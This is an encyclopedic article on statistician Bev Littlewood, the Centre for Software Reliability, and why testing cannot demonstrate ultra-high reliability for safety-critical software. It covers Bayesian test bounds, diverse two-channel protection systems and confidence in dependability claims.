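# Bev Littlewood and the limits of software dependability claims

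## Littlewood's career and the Centre for Software Reliability

Bev Littlewood is a British statistician and software engineer who founded the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, in 1983 and directed it for twenty years. Most of his work concerns how much anyone can justifiably claim, before software goes into service, about how well it will behave. This question is hardest where a failure could kill people, as in a nuclear reactor's shutdown system or an airliner's flight controls, because someone has to approve or reject the system before it has any record of operation. Littlewood is best known for arguing in 1993, with Lorenzo Strigini, then a researcher in Pisa, that the available evidence falls well short of justifying claims that software meets the most demanding requirements.

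### Basic concepts

Dependability covers reliability, safety, availability and security. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. The best measure of it depends on the system. A reactor's control system runs continuously, so the natural measure is its failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong and it has to shut the reactor down, so the relevant measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it is needed. Littlewood used the same two examples in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers.

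If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). For example, a system that fails at a rate of one per ten thousand hours has a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without a failure. If each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of handling n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

Unlike most machinery, software does not wear out, as the Institution of Engineering and Technology notes in *Computer based safety critical systems*. It fails because of design faults, which are mistakes in the design or the code. Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a spare copy gives no protection because it will fail on the same input. Replacing a broken part with a sound one makes a machine as good as it was before, but fixing a bug changes the design, perhaps for the worse. Littlewood,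 Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, give the example of a software change to some American telephone switches. Engineers thought the change too small to need testing, and it brought down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours.

Engineers also learn less from testing software than from testing a bridge. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, it is usually safe to infer that it will hold five. A program that works on one input, however, can fail on another that looks almost identical. Testers cannot try every input either. Littlewood and his co-authors imagine a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 100^50 possible inputs, and testing one per second would take around 10^92 years. Some real systems are even harder to test exhaustively, because the timing of the inputs matters as well as their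 values.

Since the 1980s, Littlewood has defended the use of probability in software reliability against the objection that programs are deterministic. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances return, so some engineers conclude that talk of software reliability is confused. Littlewood replies that the uncertainty lies mainly outside the program. Nobody knows which inputs it will receive or when one of them will trigger a fault, so the moments of failure are uncertain.

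On the same mailing list, E. Douglas Jensen, an engineer who had worked for decades on military systems, objected that failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for a classical probability model. Littlewood granted that the simple formulas above might not fit such a system, but pointed out that "stochastic" only means uncertain in time, so an irregular process is still stochastic. His reply seems right, but it only supports using probability in general. It leaves open whether an assessor can find a probability model worth trusting for any given system.

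### Early work on measurement

Littlewood took a degree in mathematics at Imperial College London in 1963 and a master's in statistics at the University of London in 1966. He joined City, now City St George's, University of London, the same year, according to the university. His first papers, written with J. L. Verrall in 1970, dealt with the statistics of irradiated RNA molecules. By 1973 the pair had turned to software and published "A Bayesian reliability growth model for computer software".

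A reliability growth model uses the record of a program's failures during debugging to estimate how reliable the program has become. In Littlewood and Verrall's model, the time to the next failure follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. After i − 1 repairs, that rate has a gamma distribution with mean α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) normally grows as the repairs accumulate. Repairs therefore tend to lower the failure rate, but any particular one may raise it. A more obvious model would assume that the program starts with some number of equally troublesome bugs and that every repair removes one, so the failure rate falls by the same amount each time. Littlewood and Verrall made neither assumption. Their approach is Bayesian, meaning that its probabilities express degrees of belief, called prior before the evidence is seen and posterior afterward.

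City awarded Littlewood a PhD in statistics and computer science in 1978. That year he presented "How to measure software reliability, and how not to" at a conference in Atlanta. He warned against applying hardware measures uncritically to software, and argued that users should care about how a program behaves in operation rather than how many bugs it contains. A program with a hundred bugs that each cause a failure once in ten thousand years will fail about once a century, whereas a program with a single bug that causes a failure every day is useless. He had already attacked a favourite hardware measure, the mean time between failures (MTBF), in a 1975 note called "MTBF is meaningless in software reliability". One problem with the mean is that a program with no faults never fails, so any chance that a program is faultless makes its expected time to failure infinite.

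In the 1970s Littlewood also modelled a program as a set of fallible sub-programs that transfer control to one another at random. The exact pattern of failures in such a system is complicated, but it approaches a Poisson process, the constant-rate case described above, if transfers of control are much more frequent than failures, as is plausible. A complicated program can therefore have simple failure statistics, and an assessor need not always model everything inside it.

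Littlewood spent 1980–81 as a visiting associate professor at George Washington University and became Professor of Software Engineering at City in 1985. From 2011 he held a half-time research post. He has been emeritus professor since 2018 and was still publishing in 2022.

### The Centre

Anderson and Atkinson (2022), in *View From The Desk*, recall that the Centre for Software Reliability began in the early 1980s as a national group of people from industry and universities who were worried by how often software failed. To give the group a formal footing, Littlewood set up a research centre at City, and Tom Anderson, who worked on fault-tolerant software, set up another with the same name at Newcastle. Anderson took part in these events and was writing nearly forty years later, in a memoir that he and Atkinson describe as gossip, but the outline fits the recorded dates, which are 1983 for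 City and, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* of Anderson, 1984 for Newcastle.

The centre at Newcastle concentrated on achieving reliability, and the one at City on assessing it. These are different problems, because a team may build a very reliable system and still be unable to show that it is reliable.

The Alvey Programme, the British government's research effort in advanced computing, provided early funding for the Centre. The largest Alvey project at City brought the Centre £750,000 between 1986 and 1990, and its partners included GEC, British Aerospace, Logica and ICL. The project addressed a problem in Littlewood's own field, where researchers had published many reliability growth models that disagreed, and nobody could tell in advance which one would suit a given program. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling* describes the team's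 methods for checking the accuracy of each model's predictions on the data at hand, so that a user could fit many models and use whichever was predicting well. The Centre counts this as a major achievement, and for ordinary software it probably was. But the method needs failure data, which is plentiful when a program is being debugged and scarce for a shutdown system that must almost never fail.

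The centres also ran clubs that brought researchers together with engineers from industry. The Software Reliability and Metrics Club first met in London in October 1984, with more than a hundred delegates, and held 68 events before it closed in 2005. The Safety-Critical Systems Club followed in 1991 and still exists. Its launch in Manchester drew 256 people, and the organisers had to move it from a small room to the main auditorium.

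The Centre for Software Reliability says that about half of City's research support has come from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and the rest from industry, charities and other public bodies in Britain, Europe and the United States. Its research has widened from software to whole systems, including the people who work in them. In a study of computer-aided breast cancer screening, for example, the Centre's researchers examined how a decision aid can lead people into errors they would not otherwise have made. Other work covers medical infusion pumps, air traffic control, computer security and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. In 2019, according to the Centre's *News*, the chip maker Intel brought the Centre into a research institute on automated driving, with $278,000 for work on how to justify the safety of such vehicles.

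### Public roles and the 1998 report

In the 1980s Littlewood advised Harlan Mills's department at IBM on the statistics behind Cleanroom, a method of software development that relies on careful specification and checking to keep faults out. Its users then measure reliability by operational testing, in which inputs appear as often as they are expected to in real use. Littlewood also co-wrote and presented an edition of BBC2's *Antenna* programme on safety-critical software, broadcast on 24 October 1990. He belonged to the working group behind *Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, an influential British statement of how much nuclear risk the public should accept, and was responsible for its section on computers.

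Littlewood's longest public appointment was to the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee, where he served from 1990 to 2005. His term covered the controversy over Sizewell B, the first British power reactor with a software-based protection system. In March 1995 the committee set up a study group on computers in safety-critical roles, which he chaired. Its members included the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, the computer scientist Brian Randell and the Belgian nuclear assessor Pierre-Jacques Courtois, along with nominees of the employers' and trade union federations. The group met sixteen times and sent small parties to Boeing, the American aviation regulator, the French nuclear authorities and a British railway signalling firm. The Health and Safety Commission published its report in 1998.

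The group was not hostile to computers. It cited the Canadian CANDU reactors, whose shutdown computers had run for a total of 288 computer-years by 1991. Every computer failure had been safe, while about one in four failures of the conventional parts had been potentially unsafe. That is a good record, but 288 years is only about 2.5 million hours, enough to support a claim of roughly one dangerous failure per million hours and not much better. The group itself wrote that operating experience was far too limited to show that any of these systems was free of design faults that might prove catastrophic.

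Littlewood and colleagues were troubled by the difficulty of showing, at the time of licensing, that a system would be good enough. This is the purpose of a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. They concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not depend on more. For comparison, they noted that the strictest of the four levels in the draft international standard for such systems corresponded to a probability of failure on demand between 10^-5 and 10^-4. They also rejected the popular approach of installing two differently written programs and assuming that their failures are independent. They called claims of extremely high reliability on that basis "not believable". No standard then in force could by itself establish that a compliant system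 was fit for its purpose. They wanted regulators to ask how much confidence a risk assessment deserved, as well as what figure it produced.

The group attributed much of this to complexity. The Sizewell B protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and roughly as much configuration data. They observed that a modern novel has about 10,000 lines, written in a language that people understand naturally.

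### Collaborators and honours

Lorenzo Strigini, one of the three collaborators who matter most for this report, was at a research institute in Pisa when he and Littlewood wrote their 1993 paper. He later moved to City, where he worked on fault tolerance and the assessment of dependability and became director of the Centre. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the paper after two decades. They stood by its basic message and wished mainly that they had emphasized confidence more.

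John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI International, came from formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish that a program has the properties its designers intended. Proof and statistics are usually separate specialties, and Rushby and Littlewood tried to combine them in one argument about reliability.

Robin Bloomfield is a founding partner of Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and a part-time professor at City. He sat on the 1998 study group and wrote with Littlewood on how much confidence an assessor should place in a dependability claim. Adelard also sells a software tool for building safety cases. More than 300 organisations use it, according to the firm's own count, repeated in City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*.

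In 2007 the IEEE Computer Society gave Littlewood its Harlan D. Mills Award, named after the man whose IBM department Littlewood had once advised. The citation in the society's *Harlan D. Mills Award* is for "leading research on the application of rigorous probabilistic and statistical techniques" to assessment in software engineering, with specific reference to systems dependability. Rushby received the same award in 2011 for contributions to software and hardware reliability, computer security, fault tolerance and formal methods. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected Bloomfield a fellow in September 2014 for "international leadership in the engineering of safety-critical systems containing software".

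## Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A civil aviation requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. American guidance for airliners calls for fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation, or fewer than one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini called targets of this order ultra-high dependability. Their other two examples were an American air traffic control system that was allowed three seconds of downtime a year and a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to be below 10^-12 per hour.

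The aircraft figure is reasonable for a fleet, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate about 100 million hours. A system that just meets the target has about a 0.1 chance of failing catastrophically at least once in that time, and an airliner has many such systems. If just one of them had a catastrophic failure rate of 10^-7 per hour, it would cause about ten catastrophes over the life of the fleet.

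Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, was less impressed by how the figure came to be applied to software. For the Airbus A320, he wrote, it came from crudely dividing an overall target of 10^-7 among many critical subsystems, not from any view of what software could achieve. The figure therefore reflects a real need, but it is not evidence that anyone can meet that need or could tell if they had.

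### Testing and fixing

The obvious way to make a program reliable is to run it, fix whatever fails and run it again. Littlewood and Strigini applied a reliability growth model to test data from a command and control system. The times below are in seconds.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
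| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The program kept improving, but each improvement took proportionally more testing. After more than twenty hours of execution, its average time between failures was still less than eighteen minutes.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one of them improves reliability less. E. N. Adams published evidence of this in 1984, from problem reports on nine IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, while at most about one fault in a hundred caused a failure every 19 months or so. A calculation from Adams's figures for one product suggests that the faults in the more frequent group accounted for about 40% of all failures, and those in the rarest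 third for less than 1%.

A fault that appears once in 5,000 years matters little in an office program. But its rate is about 2 × 10^-8 per hour, which would be more than twenty times the aircraft limit if its effects were catastrophic. No feasible amount of testing would be likely to find it.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated how long it would take to reach very high reliability by testing and removing bugs. The two NASA engineers used data from an earlier experiment on six programs and generously assumed that the observed rate of improvement would continue forever. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, with the software handling ten inputs per second. To reach it, testers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program, and finding the last would take about 340,000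 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Growth models also tend to assume that repairs work. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and an assessor cannot predict this from the earlier record. A cautious assessor therefore counts only the failure-free running since the last change. But even this can be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. A team that could retake the same test as often as it liked would eventually pass by luck. Suppose that a reactor protection system must handle 4,602 demands without a failure, but it fails on the 1,000th. The early failure suggests that the software is poor, and on their calculation the repaired version should have to pass 5,635 further demands. If the failure had come on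 the 4,602nd demand, another 2,033 would be enough.

### Testing without failures

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor can conclude from the best possible test result, in which a program runs for t0 hours without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt).

A Bayesian needs a prior belief about λ. To represent ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini gave every value of λ the same weight. The chance of a clean test is e^(−λt0), and multiplying the prior by this and rescaling gives the posterior density t0 e^(−λt0). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that posterior gives

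R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t0 e^(−λt0) dλ = t0/(t0 + t),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero to infinity. Setting t equal to t0 gives R = 1/2. In other words, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours, an assessor who starts from ignorance needs to see a billion hours of clean running.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this prior is rather unrealistic, since assessors nearly always know something about a system. They therefore repeated the calculation with a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, a and b. After a test, the assessor adds the number of failures to a and the number of hours to b, so the prior acts rather like a memory of a failures in b hours. After t0 hours with no failures, the result is

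R(t) = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a.

The ignorant assessor above has a prior with a = 1 and b = 0. In the paper's worked case, an assessor wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing without failure that the program has an even chance of surviving a million more. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 gives that result, but an assessor with this prior believed before testing that the chance of surviving a million hours was 0.458. The test raised it only to 0.5. With a = 0.5, the chance before testing has to be 0.499.

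This result does not depend much on the gamma distribution. The prior chance of surviving both the test and a million more hours is the chance of passing the test multiplied by the chance of surviving a million hours after passing it. In the worked case, the assessor was about 92% sure of a pass, so to have even odds of surviving the million hours after the test, the program needs a prior chance of about 46% of surviving both. A pass that the assessor already expected cannot greatly raise confidence in the program. An assessor who expected a failure would learn much more from a pass, but a company is unlikely to submit a flight control system that it expects to fail within six weeks.

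Classical statistics gives a similar result without a prior. To claim with 99% confidence that a system's pfd is no worse than p, the assessor needs to see n demands without a failure, where n is large enough that a system with a pfd of p would have only a 1% chance, (1 − p)^n, of no failures in n demands. This takes about 4.6/p demands. A pfd of 10^-4 therefore needs about 46,000 failure-free demands, while a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour needs 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulated the same rule for engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, with a multiplier of 3 instead of 4.6 for 95% confidence.

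Testing several copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing their aircraft system would take an expected 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

Even these figures may make the software look more reliable than it is. Littlewood and Wright warned against treating 99% confidence as near-certainty. In their example, there was still a 1% chance that the true pfd lay between 10^-3 and 1, and the analysis gave no information about where. The formulas also assume that test results are independent of one another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) write that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

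### Evidence other than testing

If a short test can only confirm a strong prior belief, the assessor needs good grounds for that belief from elsewhere. The development method could provide some. Safety standards commonly require stricter practices for more critical software, but following the strictest practices does not by itself show that a product has reached the highest reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini supposed that a method had produced ultra-reliable software in all n of its previous uses. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. The method would need 98 straight successes for the probability of another to reach 99%.

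Real projects are in a worse position than this. An earlier product counts as a success only if it is known to be ultra-reliable, and establishing that takes a very long period of use. The new project must also be similar to the earlier ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft electronically. Littlewood (2000) added in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that even plentiful data about a method would show only the average reliability to expect, and individual products would vary around it.

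Better records could reduce some of this uncertainty, but few people have kept them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence about how well the recommended practices worked. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

The 1993 paper found other weaknesses in evidence about a system's design. Models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts usually assume that the parts interact as the designer intended, but a design fault can make them interact differently. Design diversity would support claims of very high reliability if separately written versions of a program failed independently, but experiments had shown that they do not. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

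Stepwise improvement has a better record, at least outside software. Engineers take a trusted machine, strengthen the part that fails most often, and leave the new version in service long enough to confirm the gain. After several generations, an ordinary product may become extremely reliable. This can go wrong even with machinery, because reinforcing one part may shift the strain to another that cannot bear it. It is harder to be sure that a small change to software will have a small effect. Adams's data suggested that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Littlewood and Strigini still recommended small steps, with simple and well-understood interactions between parts, but did not think this solved the general problem.

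Most real safety arguments combine several kinds of evidence. In principle, Bayesian reasoning can do this easily by using the assessor's belief after studying the development method as the prior for the test. But the gain is usually modest. Suppose a good development record leaves a one-in-twelve chance that a system's failure rate is 10^-6 per hour instead of the required 10^-9. The bad system would still pass a 1,000-hour test 99.9% of the time, so a clean test lowers the assessor's doubt from 8.33% by less than 0.01 percentage points. A short test is good at exposing software that fails often, but the remaining doubt is about software that would rarely fail in the test and is still too unreliable for an airliner. Over the 100 million hours of the fleet described earlier, the bad system would fail about a hundred times.

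Software may still be very reliable even if testing cannot show it. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) cited tentative estimates, based on American aviation records, that some avionics software had failure rates between 10^-7 and 10^-8 per hour. They also cited AT&T telephone switches that were out of action for less than two hours in 40 years. But these figures became available only after very long use.

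Butler and Finelli largely agreed with this diagnosis and quoted Littlewood's earlier work to support it, so the papers are not wholly independent. They differed more in their conclusions. Butler and Finelli thought engineers could either relax the requirement to a level that tests could reach or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing. They also predicted that disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without major changes in design and verification. Littlewood was more cautious, observing in 1996 that software faults had so far caused surprisingly few catastrophes. He and Strigini still wanted to quantify reliability. They argued that engineers should, where possible, design the wider system so that its safety does not require ultra-high dependability from software. Where that is impossible, they argued, anyone weighing the system's costs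 and benefits should use the comparatively low reliability that can be shown.

### Faster computers and fixed limits

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens the argument from testing time. Ten thousand machines, each simulating flight at 1,000 times real speed, could get through 4.6 billion hours in about 19 days. Butler and Finelli had already noted that accelerated testing can work for slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second to 16 days for one that receives one input per month. They thought this was of little use for flight control, because slower systems usually need longer to process each input and checking each answer also takes time.

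In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but argued that other doubts then become more important. The test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, may not reproduce real conditions, and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, may miss a failure. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oracle would overlook some dangerous kind of error, running the same test for another billion hours does not reduce that chance.

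Ladkin and Littlewood insisted that the test harness must supply inputs with exactly the frequencies they will have in future use, not just similar ones. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never appears in the test records but occasionally arises in service, the software will fail despite a perfect history. They also described a moderately critical application whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A simulator built on the developer's understanding of the system would probably have missed this dependence.

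This reply seems sound for an airliner. To test a claim of 10^-9 per hour, a simulator must correctly represent situations so rare that nobody may ever have recorded one. The reply is much weaker for a simple protection system that needs a pfd of 10^-3 or 10^-4, because the number of tests is manageable and engineers may understand the possible demands well.

The difference between these cases also explains why Littlewood and Strigini objected to a common reading of their paper. Many later writers, including sympathetic ones, cited it as having set a limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 on the pfd that anyone can claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini had shown how much evidence a given claim needs at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether they could collect that much. They proposed no limit, though they did mention a British nuclear guideline that ruled out assuming anything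 better than 10^-4, which may have encouraged the confusion. How much evidence can be collected depends on the system, what engineers already know about similar ones, and the technology available for testing. In 2011 they pointed out that safety-related software ranged from protection systems of a few lines, with no operating system, to the large networks behind air traffic control, and called it absurd to claim that the same limits applied to them all.

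## What can still be claimed: diverse channels, possible perfection and confidence

Many protection systems have two channels, either of which can shut the plant down alone, so the system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. Testers would need about 4.6 million demands without a failure to show directly, with 99% confidence, that such a system has a pfd of 10^-6. If tests show that each channel has a pfd of 10^-3, an assessor could instead multiply the two figures to get 10^-6, but this assumes that the channels fail independently. Over several decades, Littlewood and his colleagues worked out when an assessor can take a shortcut like this, and what the assessor gives up by taking it.

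### Why two versions fail together

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the channels fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why separately written programs should not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never meet. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989).

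The explanation is that some demands are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program, picked at random from all those a team might have written, fails on demand x. The expected pfd of one version is the average of θ(x) over the demands that arise in use. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)^2, so the expected probability that both fail on the same demand is the average of θ(x)^2. This is larger than the square of the average of θ(x) unless every demand is equally hard.

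For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that any team's program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each version then has an expected pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3, but the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4, a hundred times the 10^-6 that independent failures would give. When one version fails, the demand must be a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

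If the teams use different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

system pfd = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is large when the same demands are hard for both methods. Suppose the second team's method also makes 1% of demands hard, but only a tenth of these are hard for the first team. The chance of a joint failure then falls to 10^-5. With no overlap, the two versions would never fail together, which is better than independence.

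Diversity can therefore be very useful, but an assessor rarely knows the covariance. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) thought estimating it from tests was about as hard as testing the whole system. They also knew of no way to claim a negative covariance with high confidence for a particular system.

Experience in service does not settle the matter either. Airbus flight control systems use diverse software and have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* that the individual versions may have failed so rarely that diversity contributed little to this record.

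### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood's work on a reactor protection system in the early 1990s suggested a way to avoid the covariance in one kind of design. Littlewood and Rushby developed it fully in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). In this design, channel A does everything its operators want but is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults, while channel B does very little and is simple enough that it might have none.

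Littlewood and Rushby called B "perfect" if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. A perfect B could still depart from its detailed requirements in ways that did not affect safety. Since nobody can be certain of perfection, they gave B a probability of non-perfection, or pnp.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still handle most of the demands on which A fails, but Littlewood and Rushby made the worst assumption, that it fails whenever A does. Then

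system pfd ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pfd(A) × pnp(B).

If A has a pfd of 10^-3 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.

This multiplication works because whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, and does not depend on which demand arrives. Two fallible channels, by contrast, can both fail on the same hard demand. If the assessor already knows pfd(A) and pnp(B), A's failure on a particular demand gives no further information about whether B has a fault. Zhao and colleagues compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns, one holding all the demands that could arise and the other all the programs that B's developers might have written.

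A claim of perfection may also be easier to support than a claim of extreme reliability. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011) imagined an expert who says that a program is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that its developers may have got it completely right. They thought experts would be more comfortable saying this than saying that a program is too complex to be free of faults but still has an extremely small pfd. This seems right, though it helps only where a simple channel can do the job.

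This design is harder to apply to aircraft, because they usually have no safe state that a channel can switch them to. Littlewood and Rushby therefore considered a complex channel that flies the aircraft and a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the complex channel breaks a safety rule. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's pnp, plus an allowance for parts that the two share.

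This is a large gain, but it does not reach 10^-9 per hour on test evidence. If tests supported a rate of 10^-4 per hour for the complex channel, a monitor with a pnp of 10^-3 would bring it only to 10^-7 per hour, even if the assessor took the 10^-4 as known and ignored shared parts. An alarm also helps only if something else can take over, and a false alarm can be dangerous.

### Proof as evidence of perfection

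A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is among the strongest evidence for a small probability of non-perfection (pnp), especially if a machine has checked it. Unlike a test, it covers every possible input. But the specification may be wrong, as Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993, so Littlewood and Rushby distinguished proof from perfection.

Their example of a mistaken specification came from an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. An onboard monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data connections had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as they tried to recover. Since the monitor had behaved as specified, proving it correct would not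 have prevented the incident.

An assessor who uses a proof therefore has to allow for errors in the specification, gaps in the proof and faults in the tools that checked it. Littlewood and Rushby thought that a pnp between 10^-2 and 10^-4 could be credible after these allowances. They conceded that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, so these figures are informed guesses. A single failure in testing would disprove the claim of perfection, and they held that developers would then have to replace the channel rather than patch it.

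Successful tests are less decisive than a failure. A long run without failures may mean that the program is perfect, or only that its pfd is tiny. Zhao and colleagues reported that in the worst case even an infinite run would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They proposed asking instead whether B is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its pfd is below some very small number ε. If q is the probability that it is not, then

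system pfd ≤ ε(1 − q) + pfd(A) × q.

For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10^-4 gives about a 99% chance that B never fails, so B would probably look perfect. But ε also limits the claim for the whole system. With the earlier values of 10^-3 for A and 10^-2 for q, the bound is about 1.1 × 10^-4, eleven times worse than with true perfection. To keep most of the benefit, ε would have to be well below 10^-5.

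### When doubts go together

The product rule assumes that the assessor knows pfd(A) and pnp(B). In practice the assessor is unsure of both, and evidence against one channel often counts against the other. For instance, if A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt B too.

Suppose an assessor considers two cases equally likely. In the bad case, pfd(A) is 10^-2 and pnp(B) is 10^-1. In the good case, they are 10^-4 and 10^-3. The products are 10^-3 and 10^-7, and their mean is about 5 × 10^-4. If the assessor averages each channel's figures first and then multiplies, the answer is 0.00505 × 0.0505, or about 2.6 × 10^-4, which understates the risk by about half. The error can be much larger when the bad case is unlikely. If its probability is 1%, the correct figure is about 25 times the product of the averages.

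Littlewood and Rushby argued that the only sound reason for linking the doubts is a possible fault common to both channels, such as a mistaken requirement or a shared sensor. They asked the assessor to set aside a probability C for such faults, and assumed that the system would then fail on every demand. They treated the remaining doubts as independent. If P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for pfd(A) and pnp(B) when there is no common fault, the bound is

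system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

With C at 10^-5, P_A at 10^-3 and P_B at 10^-2, this gives about 2 × 10^-5. Better channels would not lower the total much. If P_A and P_B were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5 because of C.

Littlewood and Rushby saw two ways to read this and did not choose between them. Either people should be sceptical of claims much stronger than 10^-5, or their method was too crude, because C covers both real common faults and any other link between the assessor's doubts.

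Littlewood and Povyakalo found C very hard to estimate, so they looked for results that did not need it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pfd(A) is below 10^-5 and 95% confident that pnp(B) is below 10^-2. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 10^-7, the product of the two bounds. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 10%, the sum of the two doubts, however the doubts are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-7.

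This rule is simple and requires no assumption about how the doubts are linked. But it does not limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 10% of cases. When Littlewood and Povyakalo used the same two statements to bound the mean pfd, they got about 0.05, which is useless for a safety system. If the assessor could also be certain that pfd(A) was below 10^-3 and pnp(B) below 10^-1, the bound improved to 10^-5. The bound depended far more on ruling out very bad systems than on the impressive figures in the original claims.

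### Confidence in a claim

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had already argued that assessors should put a number on their confidence in a claim. A pfd of 10^-4 held with 99.9% confidence is a stronger claim than the same pfd held with 60% confidence. Safety engineers sometimes allowed for doubt informally by collecting strong evidence for a demanding claim, such as 10^-5, and then using a weaker figure, such as 10^-3, as if it were certain.

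Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose all that an assessor will say is that there is a probability x that the pfd is worse than y. A wider risk calculation needs the chance of failure on the next demand, which is the mean of the assessor's beliefs about the pfd. The mean is largest if the pfd is exactly y when the claim is true and 1 when it is false. It is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

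An assessor with 99% confidence in 10^-4 has doubt x = 0.01 and claim y = 0.0001. The worst-case mean is therefore 0.0101, which supports a figure of only about one failure in a hundred demands. To use 10^-3 safely, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 10^-4. The doubt counts for as much as the claim and is usually much larger.

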